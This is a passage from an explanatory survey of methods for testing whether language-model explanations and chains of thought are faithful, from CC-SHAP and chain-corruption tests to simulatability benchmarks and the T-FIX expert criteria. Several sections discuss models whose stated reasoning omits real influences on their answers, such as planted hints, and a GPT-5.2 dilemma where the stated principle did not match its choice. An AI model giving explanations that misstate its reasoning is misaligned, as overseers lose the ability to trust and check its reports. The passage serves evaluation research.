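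Nguyen and colleagues prove that an explanation can be sufficient for one set of possible inputs and insufficient for another. "The writer admired the acting" might be enough to determine the label for short, enthusiastic reviews but not for long, mixed ones. Any sufficiency score therefore depends on an assumption about which inputs are possible, and SCSuff derives that assumption from the model itself. They found that the explanations of large language models were generally insufficient. The scores were only weakly related to a model's size or accuracy, so explanations from more capable models still need to be tested. Where more targeted tests were possible, their results agreed with SCSuff's.

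The inputs that a model generates may differ from those it receives in use. Sufficiency also can't be the only requirement for a good explanation. The explanation "The review is positive because the writer liked the film" would fit almost no negative reviews, but it doesn't show how the classifier reached its prediction.

*FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) contradicts the explanation and measures how far the prediction shifts. For our review, this could mean adding a hint that the acting was poor. A large shift is supposed to show that the model relied on the acting, but a model that readily follows hints might change its answer even if it had ignored the acting before. FaithLM also rewrites explanations repeatedly to raise this score. The score rose with several language models on three datasets, and the explanations became more like human ones. As with deletion tests and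 human marks, neither gain proves that the explanations became more faithful.

### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) introduced CC-SHAP, which compares the input words that influence a model's answer with those that influence its explanation. It uses SHAP, an attribution method that estimates a word's contribution by including and removing it in many combinations with other words. CC-SHAP scores each input word's contribution to the answer and to every word of the explanation. It then combines each input word's explanation scores and measures how similar they are to the answer scores.

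The table shows invented scores for three words in our film review, using cosine similarity, for which 1 means identical proportions.

| Output | "superb" | "smiling" | "thin" | Similarity to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer "positive" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| First explanation | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Second explanation | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.38 |

CC-SHAP does not check what the explanation means. If "superb" strongly influenced both the answer and the sentence "The writer loved the costumes", the score would be high even though the sentence gives a false reason. The measure is also slow to compute and has the same problems as other methods that remove words from a text.

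Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, takes word scores from a simple outside classifier instead of computing them for the language model. When DeepSeek-R1 labeled a text correctly, its explanation tended to mention more of the words that supported the label, and fewer that counted against it, than when it was wrong. Patil warns that this does not directly test faithfulness. In a check on news articles, removing the classifier's top supporting words left DeepSeek-R1 with an accuracy of 84.75%, compared with 85.37% after removing random words, so the classifier's top words apparently had little influence on DeepSeek-R1's labels.

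Parcalabescu and Frank also argue that tests like these measure self-consistency, meaning how well a model's explanations agree with its other behaviour, rather than faithfulness. A model could learn to mention every inserted word regardless of how it reached its answers. Failing a test can still reveal a problem, but passing one is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

### Looking at the model's internal activity

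Researchers with access to a model's internals can examine its computation more directly. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) uses activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two inputs, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and record how the output changes. If the output changes a lot, the copied part was important to it. The paper's measure, Causal Faithfulness, compares the parts that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation. In tests on models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, those with alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, tended to give more faithful and more plausible explanations.

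Bhan and colleagues object that such comparisons show which parts of the model were active but not what information they carried. Their method, NeuroFaith, translates the model's internal states into concepts or sentences and compares these with the explanation. In their example, a model answers "Sweden" and explains that Ingmar Bergman directed the film *Persona*. If the model reasoned from the film to its director and then to the country, one of its internal states should represent Bergman. If it had memorised a link between *Persona* and Sweden instead, its internal states might not represent Bergman at all.

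NeuroFaith works as follows:

1. Choose which part of the network to read, such as the main stream of information between layers.
2. Choose the words and layers that matter most for the answer, using earlier research or an automated search.
3. Translate the internal state at each of these points into concepts or a short text.
4. Score whether the explanation matches each translation, with a person or a language model as the judge if the translation is a text.
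5. Combine the scores by taking the lowest, the highest or the average.

The last choice can determine the score. If the explanation matches the translations at two of three points, it scores 0 under the strictest rule, 1 under the most lenient, and 0.67 if the points are averaged. The strictest rule seems too harsh for the *Persona* example, since the model need not represent Bergman at every point.

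The translation may also be wrong, in which case NeuroFaith could reject an accurate explanation. Bhan and colleagues acknowledge that the method still measures a kind of self-consistency between the explanation and an interpretation of the model's activity. Both NeuroFaith and activation patching require access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use them to audit a commercial model they can only query.

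### Damaging the chain of thought

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so an evaluator can alter it and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced four such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which they cut the chain short ("early answering"), add a mistake to it, replace it with meaningless filler such as dots, or paraphrase it. They count the chain as unfaithful if the answer stays the same in the first three tests, or if the answer changes after paraphrasing, because the wording should not matter.

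The table gives examples from *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), which scores the change in the model's confidence. The prompts contained some invented facts, such as that the baseball player Satchel Paige plays hurling.

| Test | Original chain | Altered chain | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | "Satchel Paige professionally plays the sport hurling, not baseball" | "Satchel Paige profess" | 0.96 | 0.05 |
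| Adding a mistake | "Yaoundé is a city in Cameroon as Tokyo is a city in Japan" | The last word becomes "desert" | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Filler | "horse, dog are animal" | Dots | 0.85 | 0.95 |

In the last example, the model became more confident when it lost its reasoning. It could evidently choose the answer from the question alone.

*CASE* (2026) gives formulas for two of the tests and applies them to 500 questions. Its filler score is the share of answers that change. For early answering, it reveals the chain one sentence at a time and records when the model's answer matches its final one. The early-answering score is the area above the curve of matches, and a higher score means that the model needed more of its chain. For example, if a chain has four sentences and the answer matches only once the model has seen at least two, the answer fails to match at two of the five points, counting the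 start with no sentences, and the score is about 0.4.

All these tests assume that a faithful chain is one the model needs. But a model asked whether 7 + 5 is 12 might accurately write out the sum even if it could answer correctly without it. The filler test would count this chain as unfaithful. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the model needed no extra computation. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog explains that a model can compute while it processes filler.

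A model may also depend heavily on a chain that leaves out an important influence. Researchers test for such omissions by planting a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the chain mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this test wrongly treats incomplete explanations as unfaithful, since no short text can report everything that happens inside a model. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. An omission can still matter a great deal, for example if it hides the effect of an applicant's race.

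Martin Tutek and colleagues (2025) alter the model instead of the text. They make it unlearn the knowledge in a reasoning step and check whether its answer changes. Bhan and colleagues note that the result depends on removing the right knowledge, which current methods may fail to do.

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (May 2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues examined whether the two approaches agree by training models to score better on one kind of test and then applying the other. Training on tests that alter the text improved scores on tests that alter the model in 40 of 48 cases. Training on tests that alter the model improved scores on tests that alter the text in 24 of 30 cases on one dataset and 23 of 25 on another. The two kinds of test therefore seem to measure something in common, which may be faithfulness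 or just how much a model relies on its chain of thought.

### Testing the tests

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (August 2026) reported in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* that faithfulness measures can disagree substantially about the same explanations, though disagreement alone doesn't show which measure is right. They used the measures to select explanations as examples for a model's prompt, and the choice of measure affected both which explanations they selected and how much these helped.

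In their 2025 framework, Causal Diagnosticity, Zaman and Srivastava test measures of faithfulness on pairs of explanations whose faithfulness is known. They start with a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?" and make two edited copies of a model. One has the false information that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "No", but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" is a faithful explanation for the first copy, and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer" is an unfaithful one. For the first copy, a good measure should therefore score the researcher explanation higher.

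If Z is the set of pairs, the diagnosticity of a measure F is

D(F) = (1 / |Z|) × Σ d

where d is 1 if F scores the faithful explanation higher, 0.5 if the scores are equal and 0 if it scores the unfaithful one higher. With six correct rankings, two ties and two wrong rankings, D is (6 + 1) / 10, or 0.7. Random scores would give about 0.5.

The framework has four tasks.

| Task | Example question | First copy | Second copy |
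|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher | She is a lawyer |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to which country? | The capital of France is Paris | The capital of France is Lyon |
| Object counting | How many of apple, dog and grape are fruit? | Apple is a fruit, dog an animal | Dog is a fruit, apple an animal |
| Multi-step reasoning | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood, who has 7? | Baldwin has 4 | Baldwin has 3 |

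In the analogy task, both copies also have the information that Paris is a city in France, so they can reach the right country even if Paris is not the capital. The analogy and counting tasks have 1,000 questions each, and the multi-step reasoning task has 200.

Zaman and Srivastava used synthetic explanations because a model's own explanation doesn't always mention the edited fact. They tested six measures on two models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). In each cell, the first number is for Qwen and the second is for Gemma.

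| Measure | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
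| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.66 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

The filler test did best overall. It was the only measure to score above 0.5 in all eight settings, and it outscored the other chain-of-thought measures in 29 of 32 comparisons. But it ranked only 59% of the pairs correctly for Gemma on multi-step reasoning. Other measures varied far more. On analogies, for example, CC-SHAP was nearly perfect for Gemma but much worse than chance for Qwen.

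Simulatability, which here measures whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer, was always close to 0.5. This version of the metric gives only a yes-or-no result, and both explanations in a pair lead to the same answer, so most pairs probably tied.

The chain-of-thought tests have the same weakness in their original yes-or-no form. For Qwen on fact-checking, the filler test scored 0.50 when it counted only changed answers and 0.83 when it used the drop in confidence. Continuous scores like this one also did better in most other comparisons. The main exception was paraphrasing, where they did worse on three of the four tasks. Zaman and Srivastava describe such reversals as generally small and not statistically significant.

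Continuous scores are also more sensitive to details of the test. The standard filler test replaces every character with three dots, which produces a long, unnatural text. Replacing the whole chain with a single set of three dots improved diagnosticity on every task except counting, where it stayed about the same. The standard early-answering test keeps the first third of the characters, even if this cuts a word in half. Ending the shortened chain at a more natural point reduced the difference between the two models on every task except analogy.

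An even smaller choice in scoring changed the paper's conclusion. Zaman and Srivastava's first version, from February 2025, reported that every measure often failed to beat chance. It counted ties as failures and treated any large change in the model's confidence as a sign of faithfulness, while the final version counts only drops. For Gemma on fact-checking, the filler test scored 0.28 in the first version and 0.89 in the final one. This is probably because an unfaithful explanation can confuse the model, so replacing it with dots makes the model more confident, and the first version counted that rise as a sign of faithfulness.

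### Is an edited model a fair stand-in?

Zaman and Srivastava create most of these "edited models", including those in the main experiments, by adding a new fact to an ordinary model's prompt and telling the model to use it. The faithful explanation then repeats something in the prompt, while the unfaithful one usually contradicts the prompt. A measure might rank such pairs correctly by detecting the contradiction, yet be unable to judge explanations of answers given without an added fact.

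Their own check on the edits suggests that this is a real concern. They calculated how surprising each explanation was to the model, expecting the faithful one to be less surprising, and on fact-checking it was in nearly all the pairs. Choosing the less surprising explanation would therefore have done better on this task than any of the faithfulness measures, although it doesn't test how the model reached its answer.

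On analogies, the faithful explanation was less surprising in fewer than half of the pairs, perhaps because the invented capitals conflicted with what the models had learned in training. Zaman and Srivastava therefore consider the main analogy results unreliable, including the extreme scores for CC-SHAP.

They also tried MEMIT, which changes a model's parameters and so is closer to a real edit. With Qwen, the filler test scored 0.77 on analogies but 0.50 on both fact-checking and counting. The edits were much less successful on fact-checking, which may explain the low score there. On counting, they were more successful than the prompt edits, yet the filler test's score still fell from 0.63 to 0.50. The filler test remained the best chain-of-thought measure overall, but with a smaller lead.

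When Qwen wrote its own explanations, the filler test no longer scored highest. Paraphrasing did, with scores between 0.51 and 0.67 on the four tasks, compared with 0.49 to 0.53 for the filler test. This result is hard to interpret because Qwen's explanations often omitted the edited fact on two of the tasks, analogy and counting. If neither explanation in a pair mentions the edit, neither is clearly the faithful one. Still, these explanations are closer to what a benchmark would have to score in practice.

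The results may not carry over to other models either. On fact-checking, the filler test scored 0.83 for the standard Qwen model but 0.58 for a version of the same size trained to follow instructions. It scored 0.69 and 0.54 for versions with 32 and 72 billion parameters, so the scores did not rise or fall steadily with size. All of these models are much less capable than the leading models of late 2026.

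Researchers know the right answer only because they arranged for one simple fact to determine it, as with Bastings and colleagues' planted tokens. A measure that fails even in this simple case is a poor choice for similar models and tasks. But a measure that succeeds may still miss more ordinary kinds of unfaithfulness, such as a true and relevant explanation that leaves out the main influence on the answer.

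Causal Diagnosticity also can't assess every measure. The insertion test needs a new explanation after each change to the input, so it can't score a pair of explanations fixed in advance. None of the six measures in the study was based on a model's internal activity, so the results don't show whether methods such as activation patching and NeuroFaith are more accurate than replacing a chain of thought with dots.

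## Scoring explanations by how well they predict the model

If an explanation accurately describes how a model makes decisions, reading it should help an observer predict the model's output on other inputs. Suppose a classifier labels a film review "positive" and gives the writer's praise for the acting as the reason. The observer then guesses the label for an altered review, in which the writer criticizes the acting but still enjoyed the film. Based on the explanation, the observer would probably guess "negative". If the classifier labels the altered review "positive" too, the explanation was misleading, even if it sounded reasonable.

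Researchers call this property simulatability, because the observer simulates the model. The observer can be a person or another model. To isolate what the explanations contribute, the observer makes the same predictions with and without them:

simulatability gain = A₁ − A₀

Here A₁ is the share of predictions that match the model's outputs when the observer has the explanations, and A₀ is the share without them. An observer who is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points, so a normalized version divides by the largest possible gain:

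normalized gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the normalized gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A negative value means that the explanations made the observer's predictions less accurate. Normalized scores become unstable when A₀ is high. For an observer who starts at 95%, one more correct prediction in a hundred raises the normalized gain by 20 percentage points.

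### Early tests with students

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had 32 undergraduates predict the outputs of two classifiers. One judged the sentiment of film-review sentences, and the other used census data to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. There were two tests:

- In the forward test, students studied 16 inputs with the classifier's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions.
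- In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, the classifier's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

Correct and incorrect outputs were equally common among the inputs, so students could not succeed just by working out the right answer.

Only two of the results for the five explanation methods were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11.25 points, from an average of about 71%. A method that compares each input with a similar known example raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.53 points, from about 63%. On film reviews, the changes ranged from −1.9 to +3.8 points, with margins of error of 9 to 13 points. Even the two positive results are weak evidence, because Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons and, at their 5% threshold,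 could expect about one false positive if no method worked.

### When the explanation gives away the answer

The explanation "The review is positive because the acting is superb" lets an observer predict the output without learning anything about the classifier. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI give away the answer. They don't consider this a fault in an explanation, but it inflates the measured gain in the observer's accuracy.

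In their correction, the observer is a small language model that predicts each output from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone is enough, it counts as leaking. They calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then average the two:

LAS = (gain for leaking + gain for non-leaking) / 2

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 40 points, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points. The ordinary gain is 35 points, but the LAS is 15 because it weights the two groups equally. A drawback of this weighting is that if 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% still determine half the score.

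A simpler solution, used by Hase and Bansal, is to ask the observer to predict the model's output on a different input from the one explained. The observer can be told the original output first, so an explanation that only repeats it adds no information.

### Precision and generality

When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect another "yes" to the question of whether it is hard to find pork belly there, but GPT-4 answered "no". Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, use this example to introduce counterfactual simulatability for written explanations, which they measure as follows:

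1. A language model writes several new questions related to the explanation.
2. An observer judges whether the explanation implies an answer to each question, and if so, which one. Questions without an implied answer don't count.
3. The explained model answers the remaining questions.

When an explanation implies answers to a set of questions, precision is the share of those questions on which the model gives the implied answer. If the explanation implies answers to eight questions and the model gives six of those answers, precision is 0.75. Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in the set. "All birds can fly" is more general than "eagles can fly", because it implies answers about many kinds of bird.

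On general-knowledge questions with yes-or-no answers, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, and GPT-3.5's about 77%. To test the measure, Chen and colleagues made the models justify the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The measure can therefore detect very bad explanations. But it does not compare predictions made with and without the explanation, and random guesses would be right about half the time. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, point out that it is hard to ensure that people use the explanation rather than their own knowledge.

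The observers also disagreed about what an explanation implied. In one case, the model's explanation compared the average lifespans of monkeys and humans. Some observers thought this implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", and others did not. Cohen's kappa between observers was about 0.50 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.27 on a task about which of two replies people prefer. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, so Chen and colleagues used it as the observer for the preference task.

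### ALMANACS

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) automates the whole test, again with GPT-4 as the observer. The benchmark covers 12 topics, including hiring decisions, harmful requests and moral dilemmas. Each topic has 15 scenarios with five blanks each, and each blank has 15 possible phrases. Some phrases occur only in the test questions, so the observer has to apply what it has learned to new situations. The questions have no objectively correct answer, so the observer cannot predict the model's answers by working out the correct ones.

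Before each prediction, GPT-4 receives ten similar questions with the model's answers and explanations. It never receives an explanation for the test question, which prevents leakage. GPT-4 then predicts the probability that the model will answer "yes". The main score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over all the questions:

KL = y ln(y / q) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y) / (1 − q))

Here y is the model's actual probability of "yes" and q is the prediction. A perfect prediction scores 0. If y is 0.80, a prediction of 0.60 scores 0.09 and a prediction of 0.20 scores 0.83.

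Mills and colleagues tested attention, Integrated Gradients, the model's own written explanations, and contrasting examples that had received a different answer. None of them beat the control on average across all topics. In the control, GPT-4 was given the ten questions and answers without explanations. The results for single topics were mixed. For the model Vicuna, contrasting examples lowered the divergence on harmful requests from 0.11 to 0.08, but written explanations raised it on hiring decisions from 0.10 to 0.13. For the other model, the divergence on hiring decisions was already 0.02 without explanations, so explanations could hardly lower it further.

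GPT-4 did make better predictions when given explanations known to be true, so it could use good ones. But the models being explained had only 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about explanations from today's models.

### Larger gains in 2026

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found much better results with newer models. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Six of their seven datasets consist of records, such as patients' test results or employees' job details, rewritten as short descriptions. The seventh consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each model answered a yes-or-no question or chose between two outcomes, and explained its answer. Five language models, four of them also among the 18, served as observers and predicted the model's answer to a similar case. The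 study used 7,000 pairs of cases.

Explanations helped for every model, with average gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalized gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. The smallest Qwen model scored lowest, but above a modest size, larger models did not consistently score higher. A Gemma model with only 4 billion parameters scored highest.

These gains don't prove that the models were reporting their own reasoning, because any sensible argument for the same answer might help an observer. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across the five families, the substitutes produced 88% to 95% of the original normalized gain. The remaining difference was statistically significant in every family, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models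 have some special knowledge of themselves. But most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply, so a benchmark without this comparison could easily overstate models' self-knowledge.

The average also hides serious failures. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not intervening. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve. In the ten models for which the paper reports this figure, between 6% and 15% of explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction. The explanations may not have caused all of these errors, since the count includes cases that the observers would have got wrong without an explanation.

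### How much the observer matters

The five observers gained very different amounts from the explanations. The last column follows from the accuracies that Mayne and colleagues report.

| Observer | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain in points | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 33% |
| gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 | 36% |
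| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 | 23% |

The explanations helped the two strongest observers least. Normalizing narrows the gap between observers but doesn't close it. The two strongest also made fewer predictions, so the comparison is not exact. Part of the gain came from correcting the observers' bias. Without explanations, they often predicted that the model's answer would change when it did not. In cases where the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without explanations and 20% of the time with them.

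Mayne and colleagues used five observers, which makes their results less dependent on any one of them. The observers largely agreed on how to rank the 18 models, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the size of any single gain.

### Training models to be predictable

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use simulatability as a training goal. Their method works as follows:

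1. Take a question with a hint, such as the user's opinion, and the same question without it.
2. The model answers both versions and writes out its reasoning.
3. An observer model reads the reasoning and answer for the version with the hint, and predicts the answer to the other version.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the observer gets it right.
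5. Training encourages reasoning that led to correct predictions and discourages reasoning that did not.

The model may still follow hints, but its reasoning should disclose when it does. Hase and Potts score this with the geometric mean of the share of hint-driven answers that the observer detects and the share of other answers that it recognizes as not hint-driven. If these are 80% and 90%, the score is √(0.80 × 0.90), or 85%. Training raised the score of gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, the observer detected 12% of the hint-driven answers before training and 87% afterwards, with a false alarm rate below 3%.

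Hints may not remain a useful test. In a LessWrong post about their study, Mayne and colleagues report that Anthropic retired its own hint test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 because its newer models had started to ignore such hints. But not all models ignore hints. Hase and Potts's training hints changed 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers to general-knowledge questions.

The method also works with related questions written by a language model instead of hints, but the observer's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of four datasets, it rose because the model's answers had become easier to predict even without the reasoning. This is a good reason to report how much explanations improve accuracy, and not only the accuracy with explanations. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between the two kinds of training. The models may have learned to report hints without getting better at reporting other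 influences on their answers.

### Choosing the new inputs

Mayne and colleagues paired each record with real ones that differed in at most two features. When they allowed more differences for one model, the normalized gain fell steadily, so benchmark designers could raise scores just by choosing closer pairs. No single distance is correct for every purpose, and Chen and colleagues recommend that developers and users decide which inputs matter to them. For comparisons between models, a fixed, published set of pairs at least means that every model takes the same test.

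Hase and Potts kept only related questions on which the explained model and the observer disagreed about the correct answer. The observer then can't succeed by giving its own answer and has to rely on the model's reasoning. This makes the test more sensitive, but the score no longer measures how much explanations help in ordinary cases.

Generated inputs may also be unrealistic. Hase and Bansal's program turned "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" into "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." Language models write more fluently but can still produce impossible cases. Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier method that changes one concept at a time, and it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. An explanation that fails to predict the model's response to such a patient may still be accurate for real patients.

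Using real records avoids this problem, but only where a dataset contains enough similar cases. When two features change at once, it is also hard to tell which one the explanation got wrong. For ordinary text, Mayne and colleagues had a language model make the changes and told it to keep them possible. On questions about social stereotypes, the normalized gain was 9.4% for one model and 2.9% for another. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) instead compares controlled edits to questions with questions that language models write freely, using both people and models as observers.

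### Which tasks suit the test

The measure works best when the explanation contains everything the observer needs to predict the model's answer in the new case. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1. To predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the observer must also know what the model believes about dollar bills. If the observer believes something different, the prediction could be wrong even if the explanation was faithful. This may be why Hase and Potts found no improvement on related questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

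Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found a similar contrast when they extended the test to longer outputs. Because nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, they split each explanation into separate claims about what the output should contain. If an explanation lists the key event, quotations and dates, and the summary of a new article includes two of them, precision is 0.67. GPT-4 Turbo's average precision was 0.81 to 0.89 on news summaries but 0.51 to 0.59 on medical advice.

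The high scores for news are weak evidence that the explanations help, because almost any competent summary mentions the key event. An observer could have predicted much of the content without an explanation, and precision doesn't correct for this. The low medical scores are also hard to interpret, partly because GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% for news. Limpijankit and colleagues attribute the low scores to the model's behaviour, because precision was perfect when they made the model follow its original explanation. But a new patient can share every symptom in the explanation and still need different advice because of something else in their message.

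A task with a few features and a yes-or-no decision avoids most of these difficulties. Among Mayne and colleagues' datasets, the average normalized gain was highest, at 42.8%, for predicting diabetes from eight features. It was lowest, at 6.0%, for the self-driving car dilemmas, where one Gemma model scored −30.4%. The dilemmas also have simple inputs and two possible answers, so their format probably doesn't explain the low score. The explanations may have been less faithful. For example, GPT-5.2 no longer followed its stated principle when men and women were swapped.

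## Criteria set by experts in medicine and science

Suppose a hospital model rates patients as high-risk when they are in visible distress, and its explanations give distress as the reason. An observer could use these explanations to predict the model's next answers, but a doctor might still object that distress is a poor reason for the rating. Tests of faithfulness and simulatability can't address this objection because they don't measure whether the stated reason is a good one by the standards of the field.

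*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two models correctly predict that a patient is at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One cites the patient's age of 37 and visible distress. The other cites a temperature of 102°F (about 39°C), a raised heart rate and a positive result on SIRS, a standard checklist for inflammation throughout the body. Both explanations are fluent and support a correct answer, but doctors would give little weight to the reasons in the first. It lacks what Havaldar and colleagues call expert alignment, the degree to which an explanation's claims match what experts in the field consider relevant.

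A general rating of quality can hide problems that matter to specialists. Petridis, Margaritis and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic AI in Medicine; improved performance and explainability*, built a system that makes and explains predictions about hospital patients. They had a language model rate 1,000 of the explanations on scales from 1 to 5. Overall quality was rated 3.85 for detecting fluid around the lungs and 3.86 for predicting death within 48 hours, but factual accuracy was rated 4.14 for the first task and 3.48 for the second. A separate accuracy score would still not catch the problem in the sepsis example, because the patient really is 37.

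### Writing the criteria once

Asking specialists to judge every explanation is slow. Havaldar and colleagues mention a study in which seven physicians annotated only 18 explanations of sepsis diagnoses. Some medical benchmarks, such as OpenAI's HealthBench, instead supply a separate rubric for each example. These rubrics can be very specific, but scoring an answer about a new patient requires a new rubric.

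T-FIX, which first appeared in November 2025 and was revised in 2026, evaluates every explanation for a task against the same list of criteria. The sepsis list has nine, including an age of 65 or over and a positive SIRS result, which requires at least two signs such as an abnormal temperature and a heart rate above 90. Others concern blood pressure, blood lactate, and whether doctors ordered antibiotics or blood cultures within the first two hours.

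OpenAI's o3 model searched the literature and drafted each list of criteria with citations. Ten experts (five in medicine, three in cosmology and two in psychology) then removed, added and revised criteria, leaving about 90% of the drafted ones unchanged. This may be because the drafts were good, but people also tend to accept a plausible list they are given. Asking other experts to write a list without seeing the draft would help distinguish between these explanations.

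The instructions for adding a new field make expert review optional. Without that review, a benchmark would measure agreement with a language model's literature search, and calling the result expert alignment would be misleading.

Reusable criteria also miss what is unusual about a case. Suppose a patient has recently had chemotherapy, which can weaken the immune system. A rubric written for this patient could require the explanation to mention the chemotherapy, but none of the nine sepsis criteria covers it, so a claim about it would probably receive no credit. However, a hospital that disagrees with a reusable list can change it once and rescore every explanation. Havaldar and colleagues made the lists interchangeable for this reason, although their own experts reached a consensus.

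### From sentences to a score

T-FIX extends FIX, an earlier benchmark for explanations that consist of groups of input features, such as regions of an image. FIX gives each feature the average expert-alignment score of the groups that contain it, or 0 if no group does. The explanation's score is the average over all the features in the input. Suppose an input has four features. One group contains the first two and scores 1, and another contains the second and third and scores 0.5. The features then score 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, so the explanation scores 0.56.

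Sentences are harder to score because they can repeat a point, invent a fact or spread one piece of evidence over several statements. T-FIX deals with this in four stages, using a language model for the first three:

1. Split the explanation into claims that each state one fact, and merge any repeats.
2. Drop claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help to explain the prediction. On average, 76.8% of claims pass.
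3. For each criterion, gather all the related claims and score them as a group: 1 if they fully match the criterion, 0.5 if they partly match it, and 0 if they don't.
4. Give each claim the highest score of any group it belongs to, then average over all the claims.

If an explanation has n claims, its score is

T-FIX score = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

where aᵢ is the best group score for claim i. Dropped claims and claims that fit no criterion have an aᵢ of 0 but still count towards n, so inventing facts lowers the score.

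The table applies this to an invented explanation with five claims.

| Claim | Group scores | Claim's score |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature is 102°F | SIRS: 1 | 1 |
| The heart rate is 118 | SIRS: 1; ratio of heart rate to blood pressure: 0.5 | 1 |
| Lactate is somewhat raised | Lactate of 2 mmol/L or more: 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The patient is 37 | Age of 65 or over: 0 | 0 |
| The patient looks distressed | Dropped, because the record doesn't mention it | 0 |

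The score is 2.5 / 5, or 0.5. The first two claims get full credit only because the grader scores them together. One abnormal sign is not enough for a positive SIRS result. An early version of T-FIX scored each claim separately, and Havaldar and colleagues added the grouping stage after their experts pointed out this problem.

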